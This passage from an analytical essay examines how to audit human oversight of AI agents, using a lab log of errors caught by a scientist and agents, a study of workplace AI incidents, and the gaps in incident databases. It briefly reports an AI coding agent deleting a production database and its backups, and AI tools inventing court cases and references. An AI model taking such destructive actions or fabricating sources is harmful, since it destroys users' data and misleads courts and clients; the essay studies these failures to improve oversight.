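The scientist caught 53 of the 335 errors, or 16%, and the agents caught the rest. Luthra and colleagues report that the scientist's catches often required scientific judgment or a look at the results. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was correct. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, and a specialist agent corrected the code.

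The scientist also noticed that the system had begun to favour one type of packing over the one they wanted to study, and that some results came from data with no valid signal. Catching problems like these is a good candidate for hidden safety work, because a procedure might require someone to "review the plots" but probably wouldn't specify that the spacing of the dots should match a number agreed earlier.

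The log also contains 21 mistakes by the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught 19 of them. An audit that removed the scientist should subtract these errors, just as it subtracts the invoice clerk's.

### Why logs are better evidence than postmortems

If one of those 335 errors had ruined an experiment, a postmortem would have described it in detail and probably left out most of the others, including those the scientist caught. The log includes them whether or not anything went wrong later, and it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report a near miss. It also records who caught each error, so an analyst can compare people with agents. Waymo's records of takeovers by safety drivers have similar advantages.

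However, the log includes only errors that somebody caught, so the percentages are not the probabilities of catching an error. Nobody knows how many errors were missed. If the three sessions contained another 65 errors that everyone missed, for a total of 400, the scientist's share would fall from 16% to 13%.

The log also cannot show exactly what would have happened without the scientist. An agent might have caught some of the 53 errors a few minutes later. But the scientist wrote most of the messages whose main purpose was to ask a question, and a question could have prompted an agent to find its own mistake, which would be recorded in the log as the agent's catch.

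An organisation could investigate this by using the log to restore a copy of the agents' state from just before the person caught a problem, then letting the agents continue without the person's message. This would be practical for agents working on invoices or computer code, but difficult at an X-ray source, where the sample may change and machine time is scarce.

The team's set-up also affected the results. In the second session, the scientist caught only 5% of the lead agent's errors. The lead agent could hold much less text in its working memory that day, and the software condensed its earlier messages 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Luthra and colleagues suggest this may be why the specialists had to correct the lead agent so often. The scientist's share could therefore have fallen even if the scientist was just as careful as before.

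These figures may not generalise for other reasons. They come from one scientist, one instrument and one agent platform. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections cleared up a mistaken statement without requiring any change to the work, so many of the errors were probably minor. The labels are also imperfect. Two models from another company checked every chain from error to correction and confirmed 84% and 79% respectively. A human reviewer confirmed 18 of 21.

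### Design choices behind workplace incidents

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for causes earlier, in how developers design AI systems for work. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used a language model to identify 286 that happened at work. They could match 214 of these to tasks that workers and developers had rated in a survey.

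In the survey, 202 workers and 197 developers said which traits an AI system should have for each task, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. For each incident, the model then judged whether the system had shown a trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait.

The researchers attribute 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) to unwanted traits. In legal work, for example, lawyers wanted a practical system and got an imaginative one that invented court cases. The researchers also conclude that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, because developers in the survey preferred the trait that workers did not want. However, the paper's counts (293 of 378 tasks) would give 78%.

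The counterfactual question resembles the audit, but it changes a trait of the machine instead of removing a person. An answer of no counts the trait as a cause of the incident, and that answer is too easy to give. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer is imprecise, and almost any incident caused by a wrong answer would not have happened if the answer had been right. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence that different design preferences would have prevented the incidents.

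The figure for developers is even weaker evidence, because the people surveyed were not the ones who built the systems. A developer who reported preferring speed may have had nothing to do with the product that failed, and the people who built it may have been following a manager's instructions.

Some individual cases are more useful to an auditor than the percentages. Amazon's system for managing Flex delivery drivers based dismissals mainly on punctuality, and penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic, weather or difficult routes. An analyst who imagined the process without a human manager would ask who takes a traffic jam into account. Human resources workers in the survey similarly wanted a system that could explain its decisions and was open to challenge.

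People working with AI did not always catch its errors. One South African legal team used an AI tool that invented cases, which ended up in an urgent court filing. Wang and colleagues describe another incident, in which Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report with fabricated references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. An auditor should not assume that the first person to read these errors would have caught them.

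### What the incident databases leave out

No database counts the tasks that agents completed without trouble. Suppose one agent has 20 reported failures and another has two. If people used the first agent for a million tasks and the second for 10,000, the second failed ten times as often. Without the number of tasks, the databases cannot show which agent is more dangerous or whether agents fail more often than the people they replaced.

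These reports also omit most of the failures that people prevented. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors caught inside an organisation rarely become public. They probably widened this gap by excluding 52 records in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. If Crane had walked past a developer's desk in time to stop the deletion, the AI Incident Database would probably have no entry for PocketOS. Like marine accident files, the 695 incidents are mostly errors that nobody stopped in time, so they can suggest which human checks matter but not how often those checks work.

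Press attention affects which escaped errors become public. Wang and colleagues warn that their incidents may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and cases covered by English-language journalists. The three deletions attracted attention partly because two founders posted about theirs online and the third involved Amazon. Amazon said no customer asked about the outage, and a similar fault at a smaller company might never have reached a newspaper.

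The entries often contain little about people. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Someone who read only that summary might conclude that the company needed a model better at following instructions. Crane's account contains the facts an auditor would want, such as who created the token, what he believed it could do and how little time anyone had to react.

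Wang and colleagues found that neither of the databases they used records how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. An auditor would also want to know who did the work before the agent and what that person would have checked. Few journalists are likely to ask about this, and by the time anyone investigates, the person may have left.
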